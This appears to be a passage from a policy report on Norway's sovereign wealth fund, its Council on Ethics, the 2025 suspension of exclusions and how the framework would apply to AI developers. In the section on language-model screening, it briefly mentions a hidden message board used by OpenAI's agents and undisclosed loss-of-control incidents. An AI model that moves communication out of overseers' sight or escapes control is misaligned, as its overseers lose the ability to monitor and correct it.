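All these studies may underestimate the Council's effect, because they measure only what happens after a company is excluded. Some companies changed their conduct after reading a draft recommendation and were never excluded. The threat of exclusion could therefore achieve more than exclusion itself, as long as companies believe the fund will sometimes carry it out.

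### Selling or voting?

An investor who sells also gives up its votes. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that the buyer probably cares less about the company's conduct than the seller did, so the remaining shareholders will, if anything, demand less of the company.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) used a theoretical model to compare selling shares with voting. As Chowdhury and colleagues summarise it, selling puts some pressure on a harmful company by lowering its value, but purely selfish investors buy more of the shares and undo part of the effect, whereas they cannot undo a vote in the same way.

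Voting can be powerful because each shareholder bears only a small part of a safeguard's cost. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $1 billion and spare other people $2 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would bear $1,000 of that cost. She would vote for the safeguard if preventing $2 billion of harm to strangers was worth more than $1,000 to her, as it would be to most people. If most votes belong to people like her, the company will adopt the safeguard even though it lowers profits.

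Voting does more than selling when shareholders who care at least a little can form a majority and the right question is put to a vote. Neither condition holds at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders control the votes and recent ballots have not covered dangerous capabilities. Microsoft meets the first condition. Another obstacle is that most large shareholders are funds, whose managers may feel bound to maximise returns even if the people whose money they invest would gladly pay for safeguards.

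Where founders control the company, the fund can achieve little by selling its shares or by keeping them. Selling would at least end Norway's ownership, but keeping the shares would let the fund try to persuade the company later.

### What exclusions cost the fund

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* reports that ethical exclusions have reduced the return on the benchmark index for the fund's shares by 2.42 percentage points since 2006, or only 0.03 points a year. Product-based exclusions reduced the return by 3.51 points, mostly because weapons companies did well. Conduct-based exclusions raised it by 1.10 points, with a particularly large contribution from excluding companies that had caused severe environmental damage.

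The total loss depends heavily on the measurement date. IPE reported that it was only 1.1 points at the end of 2016. A few bad years for weapons makers could shrink it again.

The fund gained from excluding companies for their conduct, which is hard to reconcile with Berle and colleagues' finding that the shares of companies excluded for conduct did especially well. Their method explains part of the difference. One of their calculations gives a small mining company as much weight as Walmart. Another weights companies by their value in the same month as the return being measured, which favours shares that have just risen. Norges Bank's figures are the better guide to what the fund lost or gained, because they follow the weights in the fund's index.

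Exclusions have cost little, mainly because the excluded companies were small. Half of those in the study were worth less than 6 billion dollars, and the largest was worth 316 billion. Alphabet was worth about 4.5 trillion dollars in mid-2026, roughly 14 times as much.

Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together make up about 12 percent of the fund's shares. If the fund excluded all five and they then beat their replacements by 10 percentage points in a year, the return on its shares would be 1.2 percentage points lower, which is more than 190 billion kroner. Those 1.2 points are half of what all ethical exclusions have cost in twenty years. Even someone who thought an equal gain just as likely might not want to take that risk with the country's savings.

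The fund would thus take a large financial risk to raise a developer's cost of capital by perhaps a hundredth of a percentage point. This is a strong argument against selling to make AI safer, but a weaker one against selling because ownership is wrong, since a duty not to own a company does not depend on whether the company reforms. Tveitdal reported that the Gjedrem committee wants financial considerations to be able to override ethical ones. If they could, the largest developers would be the hardest to exclude, however badly they behaved.

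## How many cases can the Council handle, and how fast and evenly?

The Council has five seats, nine staff and an annual budget of 20.3 million kroner (about 2.1 million dollars), or roughly one krone for every million kroner in the fund. With these resources, it has to cover about 7,200 companies. Even with a good criterion and good evidence on AI, the Council would need people with the time and knowledge to use them.

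### The people and their caseload

None of the members' biographies in the Council on Ethics' report for 2025 mentions computing. Svein Richard Brandtzæg, who chairs the Council, has a doctorate in engineering and ran the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro for ten years. Siv Helen Rygh Torstensen heads legal affairs and compliance at the oil company Equinor, Vigdis Vandvik is a professor of plant ecology, and Egil Matsen is an economist and former deputy governor of Norges Bank. Cecilie Hellestveit, a member until November 2025, is an expert in the law of war. This is a sensible mix for judging mines, bribes and armed conflicts. The report describes the secretariat as multi-disciplinary but doesn't list the disciplines.

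In 2024 the Council on Ethics worked on 268 companies and recommended excluding 15, according to the *Introduction* to its report for that year. It opened 163 new cases. By December it had closed 91 of these, issued a recommendation in eight and dropped four because the companies had left the fund. It was still investigating 47 and had not started on the other 13.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
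|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 81 | 102 | 163 | 261 |
| Companies assessed | 193 | 209 | 268 | 363 |
| Companies contacted | 71 | 69 | 76 | 76 |
| Companies that received a recommendation of any kind | 21 | 15 | 21 | 19 |
| Staff | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Budget (million kroner) | 20.2 | 18.1 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

New cases more than tripled in three years, but the Council contacted about as many companies as before and issued about as many recommendations. This is partly because many of the new cases came from going through a whole industry or a campaign group's list, and staff could close most of them quickly. But the figures are also what we would expect if nine people can exchange letters with only about 75 companies a year and issue recommendations on only about 20, however many cases come in.

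The interim guidelines have not reduced the Council's workload. The Council planned in January to carry on much as before (Etikkrådet, 2026).

AI developers would add few cases, since the fund owns only a handful of them, but each case could take a lot of work. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. If the nine staff in the Council's secretariat each work 45 weeks a year, they have 405 person-weeks in total, or just over one per company in 2025. Studying Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta the way METR studied Anthropic would take more than a quarter of that time. The secretariat might need even longer, because METR's staff already knew the subject when they started.

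### From the first letter to the decision

The Japanese companies KDDI and Sumitomo help run a state-owned telephone network in Myanmar. The armed forces took power there in February 2021. That spring, several media outlets reported that the authorities had ordered telephone companies to install surveillance software. The Council first wrote to KDDI in July 2022, about 17 months after the coup.

KDDI replied that it was trying to influence its Myanmar partner, and that leaving would deprive people of the internet access they needed for health, education and work. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude KDDI Corp* (2023) accepts that this was a dilemma. But the partner's employees could not tell KDDI what the authorities had ordered, and the Council thought it unlikely that KDDI could prevent abuses while the military held power. It recommended excluding both companies on 29 June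 2023.

Norges Bank disagreed and put them under observation on 18 December, for three years instead of the usual four. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, the bank gave weight to the steps they had taken, such as human rights checks and talks with experts.

Caterpillar's case went faster. The Council had looked at the company's bulldozers in 2024 but did not pursue the matter because deliveries to Israel had stopped. It contacted the company again in April 2025, and on 28 May Caterpillar confirmed a new order. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) records that the Council sent the company a draft on 12 June and finished it 20 days later, having received no comments.

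| Company | First dated contact | Recommendation | Bank's decision | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDI | July 2022 | 29 June 2023 | 18 December 2023 | Probably March 2024 |
| Sumitomo | – | 29 June 2023 | 18 December 2023 | Probably March 2024 |
| Caterpillar | 19 November 2024 | 2 July 2025 | By 25 August 2025 | 25 August 2025 |

The KDDI case took 11 to 12 months from first contact to recommendation, about 17 months to the decision and probably 20 to publication. The Caterpillar case took a little over seven months to the recommendation and nine to publication. It was easier because nobody disputed that the army used the bulldozers, and an international court had already found much of the destruction illegal.

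The time the bank takes varies just as much. For the recommendations published in 2025, publication came 54 to 203 days after the Council's advice, excluding two with evident misprints in their dates. The longest wait was for RLX Technology, a tobacco case that must have needed little discussion.

The Council issued recommendations on 19 companies in 2025, but only eight had led to a published decision by the end of the year. The delay mattered because any recommendation the bank had not decided on by 7 November, when the interim guidelines took effect, became only information for the bank.

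Frontier developers release models much faster than the Council decides cases. Anthropic released new versions of its Claude Opus model in May, August and November 2025, about one every three months. At that pace, a developer would release five or six versions between the first letter and the decision in a case as slow as KDDI's, and about 16 during a normal four-year observation.

This matters less if the Council judges the developer instead of the model. How a company handles alarms, or treats staff who want to stop a test, will usually outlast any one model. Observation also gave KDDI and Sumitomo time to make changes they could not have made in a month. But a military government that has held power for two years will probably still be spying on people next year, while a gap in a developer's monitoring may be fixed within a week, and a new one may have appeared by then.

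The Council can speed up when it has to. In August 2025, after the finance ministry asked about its work on Israeli companies, the Council promised shorter deadlines for companies in conflict cases, more staff time and quarterly reviews. It also admitted that it might have been able to find and assess some information earlier. These measures would help with AI cases too, but shorter deadlines give companies less time to correct the Council's mistakes, and AI cases would contain many technical details that the Council could get wrong.

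### Would hiring an expert solve it?

In 2017 the Council brought in a nuclear weapons specialist for the fairly narrow job of helping it identify key components. Such advice stays useful for years because weapon designs change slowly. But whether to exclude submarine makers was not really a technical question, and it went to the Mestad committee and then to politicians.

An AI specialist could do a similar job for the draft criterion by advising on which models count as "advanced" or what a serious test for biological weapons should include. A closer precedent is the assessment the Council commissioned of welfare indicators for chickens raised for meat, which are signs of how well or badly a producer treats its birds. A list of indicators for AI developers would let staff without a computing degree ask every company the same sensible questions.

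The list would soon go out of date, however, so the Council would need a specialist on call for years. It would also need help with individual cases, such as noticing what was missing if OpenAI sent it a technical account of its repaired monitoring. If no Council member could follow that discussion, the adviser would in effect make the decision. Many of the best-qualified advisers have worked for the developers, hope to work for them or depend on them for access.

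Money and time are short as well. The Council's two million dollars a year already has to cover nine staff, two monitoring services and every factory investigation, which leaves little for hiring people whom AI companies also want. Its work on migrant labour in Taiwan shows that cases can be delayed even when the expertise is easy to buy. Consultants surveyed companies there in 2024, and the Council on Ethics' *The work under the various criteria* announced a closer look at some of them in 2025. A year later, the Council expected to investigate companies in Taiwan in 2026.

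An expert also cannot make a developer open its records. The nuclear specialist could work largely from general knowledge of how the weapons are built, but an expert who knows how good monitoring works cannot tell from that knowledge whether a particular company switched it off.

### Screening by language model

NBIM now has a much faster way to do the first step. Since 2025 it has used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search public information about every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. RTÉ's *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* reports that within 24 hours the tools flag possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud. NBIM says it has several times sold shares in flagged companies before other investors reacted.

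The tools help most with small companies in emerging markets, where the only report of a scandal may be in a local newspaper that no one in Oslo reads. If the Council wrote to KDDI late because it missed the press reports, a tool like this might have saved it a year.

The tools' effect on NBIM's decisions is less clear. In 2024, before it had them, NBIM screened 533 companies entering the index and avoided or sold 27, or 5 percent, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s NBIM engages hundreds of companies on climate risk in 2024*. The share in 2025 was 4 percent. The two counts may not include every company NBIM sold soon after buying it, and RTÉ gives no figures for false alarms.

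For AI safety, this kind of screening could find a little-known company that sells face recognition to a secret police force, or detect that a developer has quietly deleted a promise from its safety framework. But it can only find what has been published. In June 2026, no search of public sources would have found the message board that OpenAI's agents were using, or the loss-of-control incidents that California says OpenAI had not disclosed. Unlike a small Indonesian mine, the big developers are also the subject of thousands of articles, many of which repeat one another, so a model that flags every accusation would not save much work.

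A person still has to check each flag, because language models sometimes invent facts and often repeat people's mistakes. The tools produce a suspicion within a day, but most of the 17 months in KDDI's case were spent on the work that followed.

### Does the Council treat like cases alike?

With more suspicions than it can investigate, the Council has to choose, and its choices have drawn criticism. A detailed attack comes from JLens' *An analysis of the Government Pension Fund Global’s application of ethical exclusion*. JLens advises investors on Jewish values and is affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. It calculated an exclusion rate for each country, counting only exclusions for conduct:

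exclusions ÷ (companies the fund still holds + exclusions)

For Israel this gave 23 ÷ (50 + 23), or 32 percent, by far the highest rate of any country. Egypt had 7 percent because of one company, China had 2 percent, and Qatar and Turkey had none. JLens compared these rates with Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties, which run from 0 to 100. Israel scores 73, Qatar 25 and China 9. JLens concluded that the fund applies a double standard.

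The 32 percent figure overstates the exclusion rate. It includes 11 companies that NBIM sold in August 2025 but did not exclude. JLens openly chose to count them as exclusions because NBIM had referred to the war in Gaza. Without them, the rate is 12 ÷ 73, or 16 percent. Adding the five Israeli banks that Norges Bank excluded two weeks after JLens's cut-off date brings it to 17 ÷ 73, or 23 percent. Israel stays at the top of the table at any of these rates.

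JLens's conclusion is less sound than its arithmetic. A Freedom House score describes how a country is governed, while the Council asks what a particular company has contributed to. The Council's cases against two of the excluded Israeli companies had nothing to do with the Palestinians. Cognyte sold surveillance software to governments elsewhere, and Delek looked for oil off Western Sahara. Delek's exclusion also contradicts JLens's claim that there are no recent examples of the Council acting over a disputed territory other than the West Bank. The low rate for Russia means little, because the fund has already decided to sell all its Russian shares and the Council no longer monitors those companies. JLens lists PetroChina among the companies that the fund still owns despite controversy, but in 2020 the Council recommended excluding it for corruption, and the bank chose three years of dialogue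 instead.

The Council on Ethics says it gives priority to particularly serious cases, including those linked to escalating conflicts. It has paid more attention to the West Bank and Gaza than to any other set of cases. Of about 150 companies linked to conflict areas that it assessed between 2020 and August 2025, more than 80 had links to those two territories.

Severity is a good reason to examine Gaza closely, but it doesn't answer JLens's best question, which is whether the Council examined Turkish companies in northern Cyprus or Chinese companies in Tibet as closely. Outsiders cannot compare the cases the Council dropped, because it normally publishes its reasoning only when it makes a recommendation.

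The availability of evidence may explain some of the difference. UN bodies, an international court and the press have documented the Israeli settlements for decades, while an investigator would struggle to begin work in Tibet. A council that insists on good evidence will therefore tend to exclude more companies over their conduct in places where people can collect it. With AI, such a council would be more likely to exclude American developers, because their employees write open letters and state attorneys general sue them, than Chinese developers that may be no safer.

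Large companies may also be treated more leniently. The Council recommended excluding PetroChina, Rio Tinto, KDDI and Sumitomo, but the first two got dialogue and the other two got observation. All four are large, though they may also have been the companies most likely to respond to a large shareholder. Caterpillar is a strong counterexample, since the fund sold its holding, which had been worth 24.4 billion kroner at the end of 2024. But the fund's holding in Alphabet is about 20 times as large, and no exclusion so far has shown whether the bank would sell a holding of that size.

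### Four exclusions in ten years

A vaguely worded rule on AI could end up being used as rarely as the criterion on greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2016 that criterion has allowed the bank to exclude companies whose emissions are "unacceptable". The Council has recommended excluding five companies under it, and the bank has excluded four, all Canadian oil companies. Tveitdal points out that nobody has defined how high emissions must be to count as unacceptable, and the Gjedrem committee wants to keep the wording as it is. The coal criterion, which has numerical limits, has led to 65 exclusions.

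Vague wording can't be the only cause, because "severe environmental damage" also has no numerical threshold, yet 27 companies are excluded on that ground alone. A mine that destroys a rainforest stands out from other mines, whereas nearly every company emits greenhouse gases, and somebody has to decide what level is unacceptable. AI safeguards are more like emissions, because every large developer has some safeguards and some critics who consider them inadequate. Under a criterion worded only as "grossly inadequate", the Council might find it safest to recommend excluding only one or two extreme cases.

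Numerical criteria can leave gaps. The coal criterion at first counted only the share of a company's business that came from coal, so a very large company could burn huge amounts and stay in the fund if it did enough other business. The ministry closed that gap in 2019 by adding limits in tonnes and megawatts. AI safeguards have no comparable unit of measurement, so an AI criterion would probably have to rely on whether specific events happened, such as a developer releasing a model without the tests it had promised to run.

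## Why did Norway suspend the Council's power to recommend exclusion?

On 25 August 2025 Norges Bank announced that it had excluded Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. Ten weeks later the Storting stopped the Council from recommending any more exclusions. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the Council would apply the same reasoning to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

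### The case against Caterpillar

The case concerned the D9, a bulldozer that Caterpillar sells as a civilian machine. Caterpillar had no contract with the Israeli army. It sold the bulldozers to the US government, which passed them on to Israel through its Foreign Military Sales programme. Others then added armour and weapons, and in some cases remote control.

This gave Caterpillar a decent defence. The company told the Council that it was hard to track how its equipment was used after delivery, and that the American authorities made their own checks before exporting it.

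The Council on Ethics had accepted part of this argument in its report for 2024. A digger may have several owners over many years, so its maker can hardly answer for everything they do with it. But the Council thought the D9 case was "of a fundamentally different nature". Caterpillar knew where these bulldozers were going, because Israel was practically the only country that received them through the American programme. The Israeli army had used them for decades, and Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent illegal use.

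The law was also unusually clear, so the Council did not have to settle a disputed legal question itself. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice found that Israel broke international law by demolishing Palestinian homes as punishment, and by demolishing buildings for lacking permits that it rarely gave Palestinians. A UN office had counted 12,936 demolished properties in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009.

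The fund held 21.8 billion kroner in Caterpillar's shares and bonds at the end of June 2025, according to IPE. That was more than three times its holding in the five Israeli banks that Norges Bank excluded at the same time as Caterpillar.

### From the sale to the vote

The US State Department protested. Stoltenberg later acknowledged that the United States had publicly raised its concerns, according to *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

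On 23 October, at the Socialist Left Party's request, he made a statement to parliament about the fund's Israeli investments. The full text is in Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), the official record of debates. He argued that war and new technology had made the ethical rules outdated and that it was time to review them. He did not propose suspending anything, and he mentioned neither Caterpillar nor the American protest.

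That proposal came on 4 November, when the governing Labour Party asked parliament to halt recommendations and decisions on exclusion until Norway had a new framework. Labour's Frode Jacobsen said that parliament could not risk decisions that changed the character of the fund in the meantime. Henrik Asheim of the Conservatives supported the proposal but sharply criticized how it had come about. His party had asked in June for a full review, and the government had replied that it was too early. Stoltenberg had repeatedly assured parliament that the system worked. Asheim complained in the debate, recorded in Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2025), that Norway was now running one of the world's largest funds by rushed decisions.

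The 169-seat parliament passed the proposal by 85 votes to 17, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported. Labour voted against its usual allies and relied on the conservative opposition. On 7 November the Ministry of Finance issued the interim guidelines, and the government appointed the Gjedrem committee.

### Stoltenberg's argument

Stoltenberg argued that AI, data analysis and space technology have become central to warfare, as they are to civilian life. Companies that supply widely used software also supply cloud services for weapons systems, which makes it harder to say when a company contributes to a violation.

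He then pointed to a report in which Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, wrote that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gave Israel "virtually governmentwide access" to their cloud and AI technologies. Stoltenberg told parliament that it had to be prepared for the Council to investigate such companies. The Council had written earlier that year that it was already assessing several technology companies.

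The seven most valuable companies made up 16 percent of the value of the fund's shares. Stoltenberg argued that the fund could hardly remain a global index fund if it could not own the world's largest companies. On 10 November he said that the Caterpillar sale had risked setting a "template", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), which reported that technology holdings worth up to 230 billion dollars were at stake.

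That figure only makes sense if the fund had to sell about seven companies. With about 70 percent of the fund in shares, the calculation is:

2.1 trillion dollars × 70% × 16% ≈ 235 billion dollars

The fund's holdings in the three companies that Albanese named were worth about 1,161 billion kroner (about 120 billion dollars) in mid-2026, roughly half of the headline figure.

Stoltenberg also said that without the seven companies the fund would have been 1,140 billion kroner smaller after five years, which is nearly two years of withdrawals at the 3 percent the government may normally spend. This argument is weak because he chose the companies after they had done well. His argument about the index is better. The seven companies make up a sixth of the fund's shares, so without them the fund would follow the world market less closely, whether they rose or fell.

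His best point was that nobody in the system was responsible for considering this. The Council judged companies one at a time, and neither it nor Norges Bank was supposed to weigh considerations beyond those in the guidelines. The guidelines did not limit how much of the fund could be excluded. Individually reasonable decisions could therefore have added up to a fund that parliament had never approved.

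### Were the technology companies at risk?

Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the Council in protest, said Norway's Big Tech holdings were not at risk and that the decision to pause the Council's work "had no root in reality" (Bloomberg, *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). As a member, she knew far more about the Council's cases than most of the politicians who voted. She also had a reason to defend its work, as Stoltenberg did to defend his decision.

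The politicians' claims about the Council went further than the public evidence. Stoltenberg told parliament that the Council might investigate large technology companies, and told the Financial Times that it had planned to look into Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet soon. Asheim, citing Stoltenberg, told parliament that the Council was already investigating several of the world's largest companies. According to Stoltenberg, the Council had written that it was assessing several technology companies under its criteria for human rights and war. He did not say that the Council had named the companies, and there is no public sign of a draft recommendation against Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet.

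Would the reasoning about Caterpillar have covered them? The table compares the two kinds of case.

| | Caterpillar's bulldozers | Cloud and AI services for Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The US government, which passed them on to Israel | The Israeli government itself, in Google's case |
| Product | A civilian machine that others adapted for the army | Mostly standard services that can also serve an army |
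| Link to violations | Visible, and documented by the UN for years | Alleged by Albanese and the press, but hard for outsiders to see |
| Control after the sale | Very little | The supplier can in principle cut off the service |
| Precautions | None, in the Council's view | Company policies, whose effect investors dispute |

A case against a cloud company would have been stronger on closeness and control but much weaker on evidence. The Council would have had to show that a particular service helped the army commit particular violations, rather than helping a ministry with civilian work such as sending out tax forms. It could perhaps have shown this if a company had built something specially for the army.

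The Council had also become stricter. Asheim said that it applied a lower threshold than before, and there is some truth in this. According to a text published by the Norwegian government (2025), the Council had come to expect more care from companies linked to Gaza and the West Bank because the violations there had become more serious.

About one in ten of the Council's cases had led to exclusion, observation or engagement. If that rate applied to each of the three companies independently, the chance of a measure against at least one would have been about 27 percent, and against all three 0.1 percent. But the cases were not independent, because the companies sell similar services and the same argument could have led to measures against two or more of them, which is what Stoltenberg meant by a template. The chance of measures against all three was therefore higher than 0.1 percent, though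 a sale of all seven still looks very unlikely.

The Council also could not have forced a sale. Norges Bank could have chosen dialogue or observation for Microsoft, as it had for Rio Tinto and KDDI. But it would have had to explain its choice publicly, and the guidelines did not list the size of the holding as a reason.

On this evidence, Hellestveit is right that the fund was not close to a large sale. But she goes too far in claiming that the concern had no basis, because the Council was assessing technology companies and had just shown that it would recommend excluding a large American one. Stoltenberg identified a gap in the rules but exaggerated how soon it would matter and how much the fund would have to sell. He could have asked parliament to limit exclusions of the very largest companies during the review and let the Council continue its work on the rest.

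The American protest probably contributed to the suspension, but the public record does not show that Stoltenberg would have acted differently without it. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left Party, accused the government of accommodating Donald Trump and "tech oligarchs". More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, as Reuters noted, so a Norwegian finance minister would be careless to ignore the American government. In his October statement, Stoltenberg warned that the fund had to be seen as a financial investor to keep its access to foreign markets.

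### Does size buy immunity?

Arild Hermstad, then leader of the Greens, said the vote meant that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". The pause protects small companies from exclusion too, so this isn't literally true. But NBIM can still sell a company on financial grounds, and it does so mainly when the investment is relatively small. The fund could therefore still sell its shares in a small mining company with a terrible record, but in practice not its shares in Alphabet.

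There is a reasonable argument for treating large companies differently. The fund has a duty to provide for future generations, and excluding a large holding puts more of their money at risk. According to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), a unanimous parliament had considered this duty as important as the duty to avoid serious violations. If so, the financial cost of exclusion should sometimes decide a borderline case.

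But a company's market value does not make its conduct less harmful. The argument is therefore fairly good when a company is distantly linked to a moderate violation, and gets weaker as the violation becomes graver. Someone who would keep Microsoft in the fund whatever it did does not think the two duties are equal.

### How the interim guidelines work

The interim guidelines left the ethical criteria and their numbering unchanged. The Council still monitors and contacts the fund's companies and collects information. When it finds an unacceptable risk, using the same threshold as before, it sends Norges Bank a risk assessment.

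The bank then chooses between active ownership and selling its shares within its ordinary mandate. It cannot exclude the company or put it under observation. Existing exclusions remain in force, and the Council can still recommend ending them.

The Council publishes its advice to lift an exclusion or end an observation, but not its risk assessments, so the public now learns its view of a company mostly when that company has improved.

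Companies also lost their right to comment on a draft recommendation. *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Finansdepartementet, 2025) explains that the ministry removed this rule because there would be no such recommendations. The Council may still ask a company for its view, but that possibility is worth less to the company than a right to see the case against it. The Council also used companies' comments to find its own mistakes.

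Parliament also asked for faster reactions when war suddenly changes the conditions for investing in a country, and for Norway to keep meeting its obligations under international law. The ministry thinks an investment in a single company is unlikely to breach those obligations. If the bank is in doubt, it should seek advice and, if necessary, sell.

The Council thus kept nearly all of its ability to investigate but lost most of its influence over anyone except the bank. Nine months into the pause, Hellestveit said that Norway had lost power as a driver of ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*). She may be right, but outsiders can hardly test this while the assessments are secret. If the assessments had led NBIM to persuade ten companies to change, the public might not know.

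### What the government asked the Gjedrem committee

The committee's mandate, in Regjeringen's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025), contains several questions that could matter a great deal to technology companies:

- Should the rules distinguish more clearly between products made for a particular use and products with many uses, including military ones?
- Should it matter how large a share of a company's business is linked to the violation?
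- How should the rules treat a company that does something because its home country's laws require it?
- Should Norway's wider economic, foreign policy and security interests count?
- Should the publication of recommendations and decisions change?

The government did not dictate the answers, and Jacobsen had told parliament that the review could make some rules stricter. But a yes to any of the first four questions would probably benefit a large American cloud company, since it sells standard services, earns most of its money elsewhere, follows American law and is based in Norway's most important ally.

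### What the committee proposed

The nine-member committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. The committee proposed that the Council remain independent and keep assessing whether companies carry an unacceptable risk, but no longer say what the fund should do about them. Norges Bank would decide that. It would normally try active ownership first, but could still exclude a company if engagement failed.

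| | Rules until November 2025 | Interim guidelines | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Council sends the bank | A recommendation, usually to exclude or observe | A risk assessment | A risk assessment |
| What the bank can do | Exclude, observe or engage | Engage, or sell on financial grounds | Normally engage first; exclude if that fails |
| Role of financial considerations | None in the ethical assessment | None in the Council's assessment | May sometimes outweigh ethics |
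| What the public sees | Decisions and recommendations, even when they differ | Advice to end an exclusion or observation | Exclusions and the reasons for them |

There is a good case for separating the assessment of a company from the choice of measure, because the Council could never recommend engagement. Its members might also judge a large company more frankly if their finding were not also advice to sell 500 billion kroner of shares.

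The disadvantage is that the bank alone would decide how serious the consequences should be. Its main task is to earn a high return, and dialogue costs almost nothing, while exclusion might cost a lot. Under the old rules the bank had the same choice, but it had to explain itself when it rejected the Council's advice. If the Council no longer recommends a measure, the bank has no advice to reject and therefore no decision it must explain.

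The proposal that financial considerations may override ethical ones makes this worse. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that the proposal would in practice weaken the fund's climate requirements. It could weaken the conduct-based criteria in the same way, most of all for the largest holdings. Much would depend on how large a financial loss must be to justify keeping a company. If the threshold were 1 percent of the fund's value, for instance, only a handful of companies could benefit, but if any measurable loss were enough, the bank could defend keeping almost any company.

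The committee also wants an exception to the ban on makers of nuclear weapons. It would cover companies based in countries that have nuclear weapons, belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are allied with Norway: the United States, Britain and France. The fund could then own companies such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. Stoltenberg calls the current position a paradox, because Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent and buys warships from BAE while refusing to own its shares. Bergstø had answered this argument in parliament a year earlier, saying that buying equipment the country needs is very different from investing in nuclear weapons.

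Finally, the committee wants Norges Bank to plan for wars and rehearse different scenarios, so that it can react faster.

### What would stay public?

Accounts of the proposal seem to contradict each other. NHH, whose professor Alexander Cappelen sat on the committee, reports that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should remain public. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the broadcaster NRK, Tollersrud (2026) writes that the Council's advice to Norges Bank will not be published.

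The bank could publish each exclusion with its reasons while the Council's own assessment stayed between the Council and the bank. This would make only a modest difference to an excluded company if the bank explained its decisions as fully as the Council used to. The Council's published case against Caterpillar, for example, was nine pages long and cited its sources.

The difference would be much greater for a company that the bank did not exclude. The old rules made the Council's argument public even when the bank rejected it, which is why anyone can read what the Council thought of KDDI. Under the proposal, the public would probably not learn the Council's view while the bank was engaging with the company, and some engagements last a decade.

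Tollersrud also reports that the committee wants the bank to be very careful about how it announces such decisions, because being on the fund's blacklist can be a heavy burden for a company. That caution is fair to a company that has been wrongly accused. But part of the burden comes from other people reading the reasons for the decision, and the studies of share prices suggest that public criticism hurts a company at least as much as the sale of its shares does.

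### The reactions

Most of the public argument in October 2026 was about nuclear weapons rather than the Council. Oda Indgaard of the Greens called the proposal "completely crazy", and the Liberals found it "enormously problematic". *Kraftige reaksjoner på oljefond-råd* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026) also lists the Red party among the critics. The Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Raymond Johansen, a former Labour politician who leads Norwegian People's Aid, said that anyone who saw nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity had not understood the risk.

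The Progress Party was pleased with the report, and the Conservatives more cautiously called it "a good starting point". Bergstø said the report showed that pausing the Council had been a mistake.

Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, made the objection that matters most for AI. He thinks weakening the Council invites political interests at home and abroad to put more pressure on the Norwegian authorities. An independent council let a finance minister tell an angry ambassador that the decision was not his to make, but after the events of 2025, ambassadors know that parliament can change the rules within a fortnight.

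Foreign pressure has come from the UN as well as Washington. In March 2026 a UN working group on business and human rights wrote to Norway's foreign minister about the fund's ethical management. Stoltenberg replied because he is responsible for the framework (Ministry of Finance, *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations*, 2026).

In November 2025, the Council on Ethics welcomed the review and noted the "political disagreement" over companies connected to Israel and Gaza. But in its report for that year, it concluded that the old guidelines had generally worked well in protecting the ethical considerations on which politicians agreed. This suggests that the Council thought the suspension was unnecessary, though a body appointed by the ministry is unlikely to say so directly.

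The interim guidelines apply until parliament adopts a new framework. Prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre said in October that the report would go through a public consultation, after which the government would make a proposal. The matter then goes to parliament. According to Norway's News in English, Labour needs both the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budgets, so those parties have some bargaining power. But Labour could also change the fund's ethics rules with conservative votes, as it did in 2025.

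### Too large to exclude

Norway suspended the Council's power to recommend exclusion when the Council might have used it against Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon over their work for Israel. This is a problem for AI oversight because the developers most in need of scrutiny are among the fund's largest holdings. There is no reason to expect Norway to be more willing to let the Council act against them over the risk of an AI accident.

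These companies also matter to the United States, an ally of Norway. The United States protested when the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, a bulldozer maker, and the American economy and armed forces depend far more on Alphabet and Microsoft. If Norway declared either company too reckless to own, American officials would probably treat it as a hostile act, even if Norwegian ministers explained that the fund is only a financial investor.

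Some ideas in the committee's mandate would suit AI badly, such as a more lenient rule for products with many uses. Frontier models are so general-purpose that the rule would apply to nearly everything their developers sell. Leniency makes sense for diggers because the manufacturer loses control of them once they are sold. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer the same day. Developers lose control as a digger manufacturer does only when they release models that anyone can download.

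Measuring the share of a company's business linked to the violation would be just as misleading. If an Alphabet model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm to the victims would be the same whether the model brought in 1 percent of the company's revenue or 90 percent.

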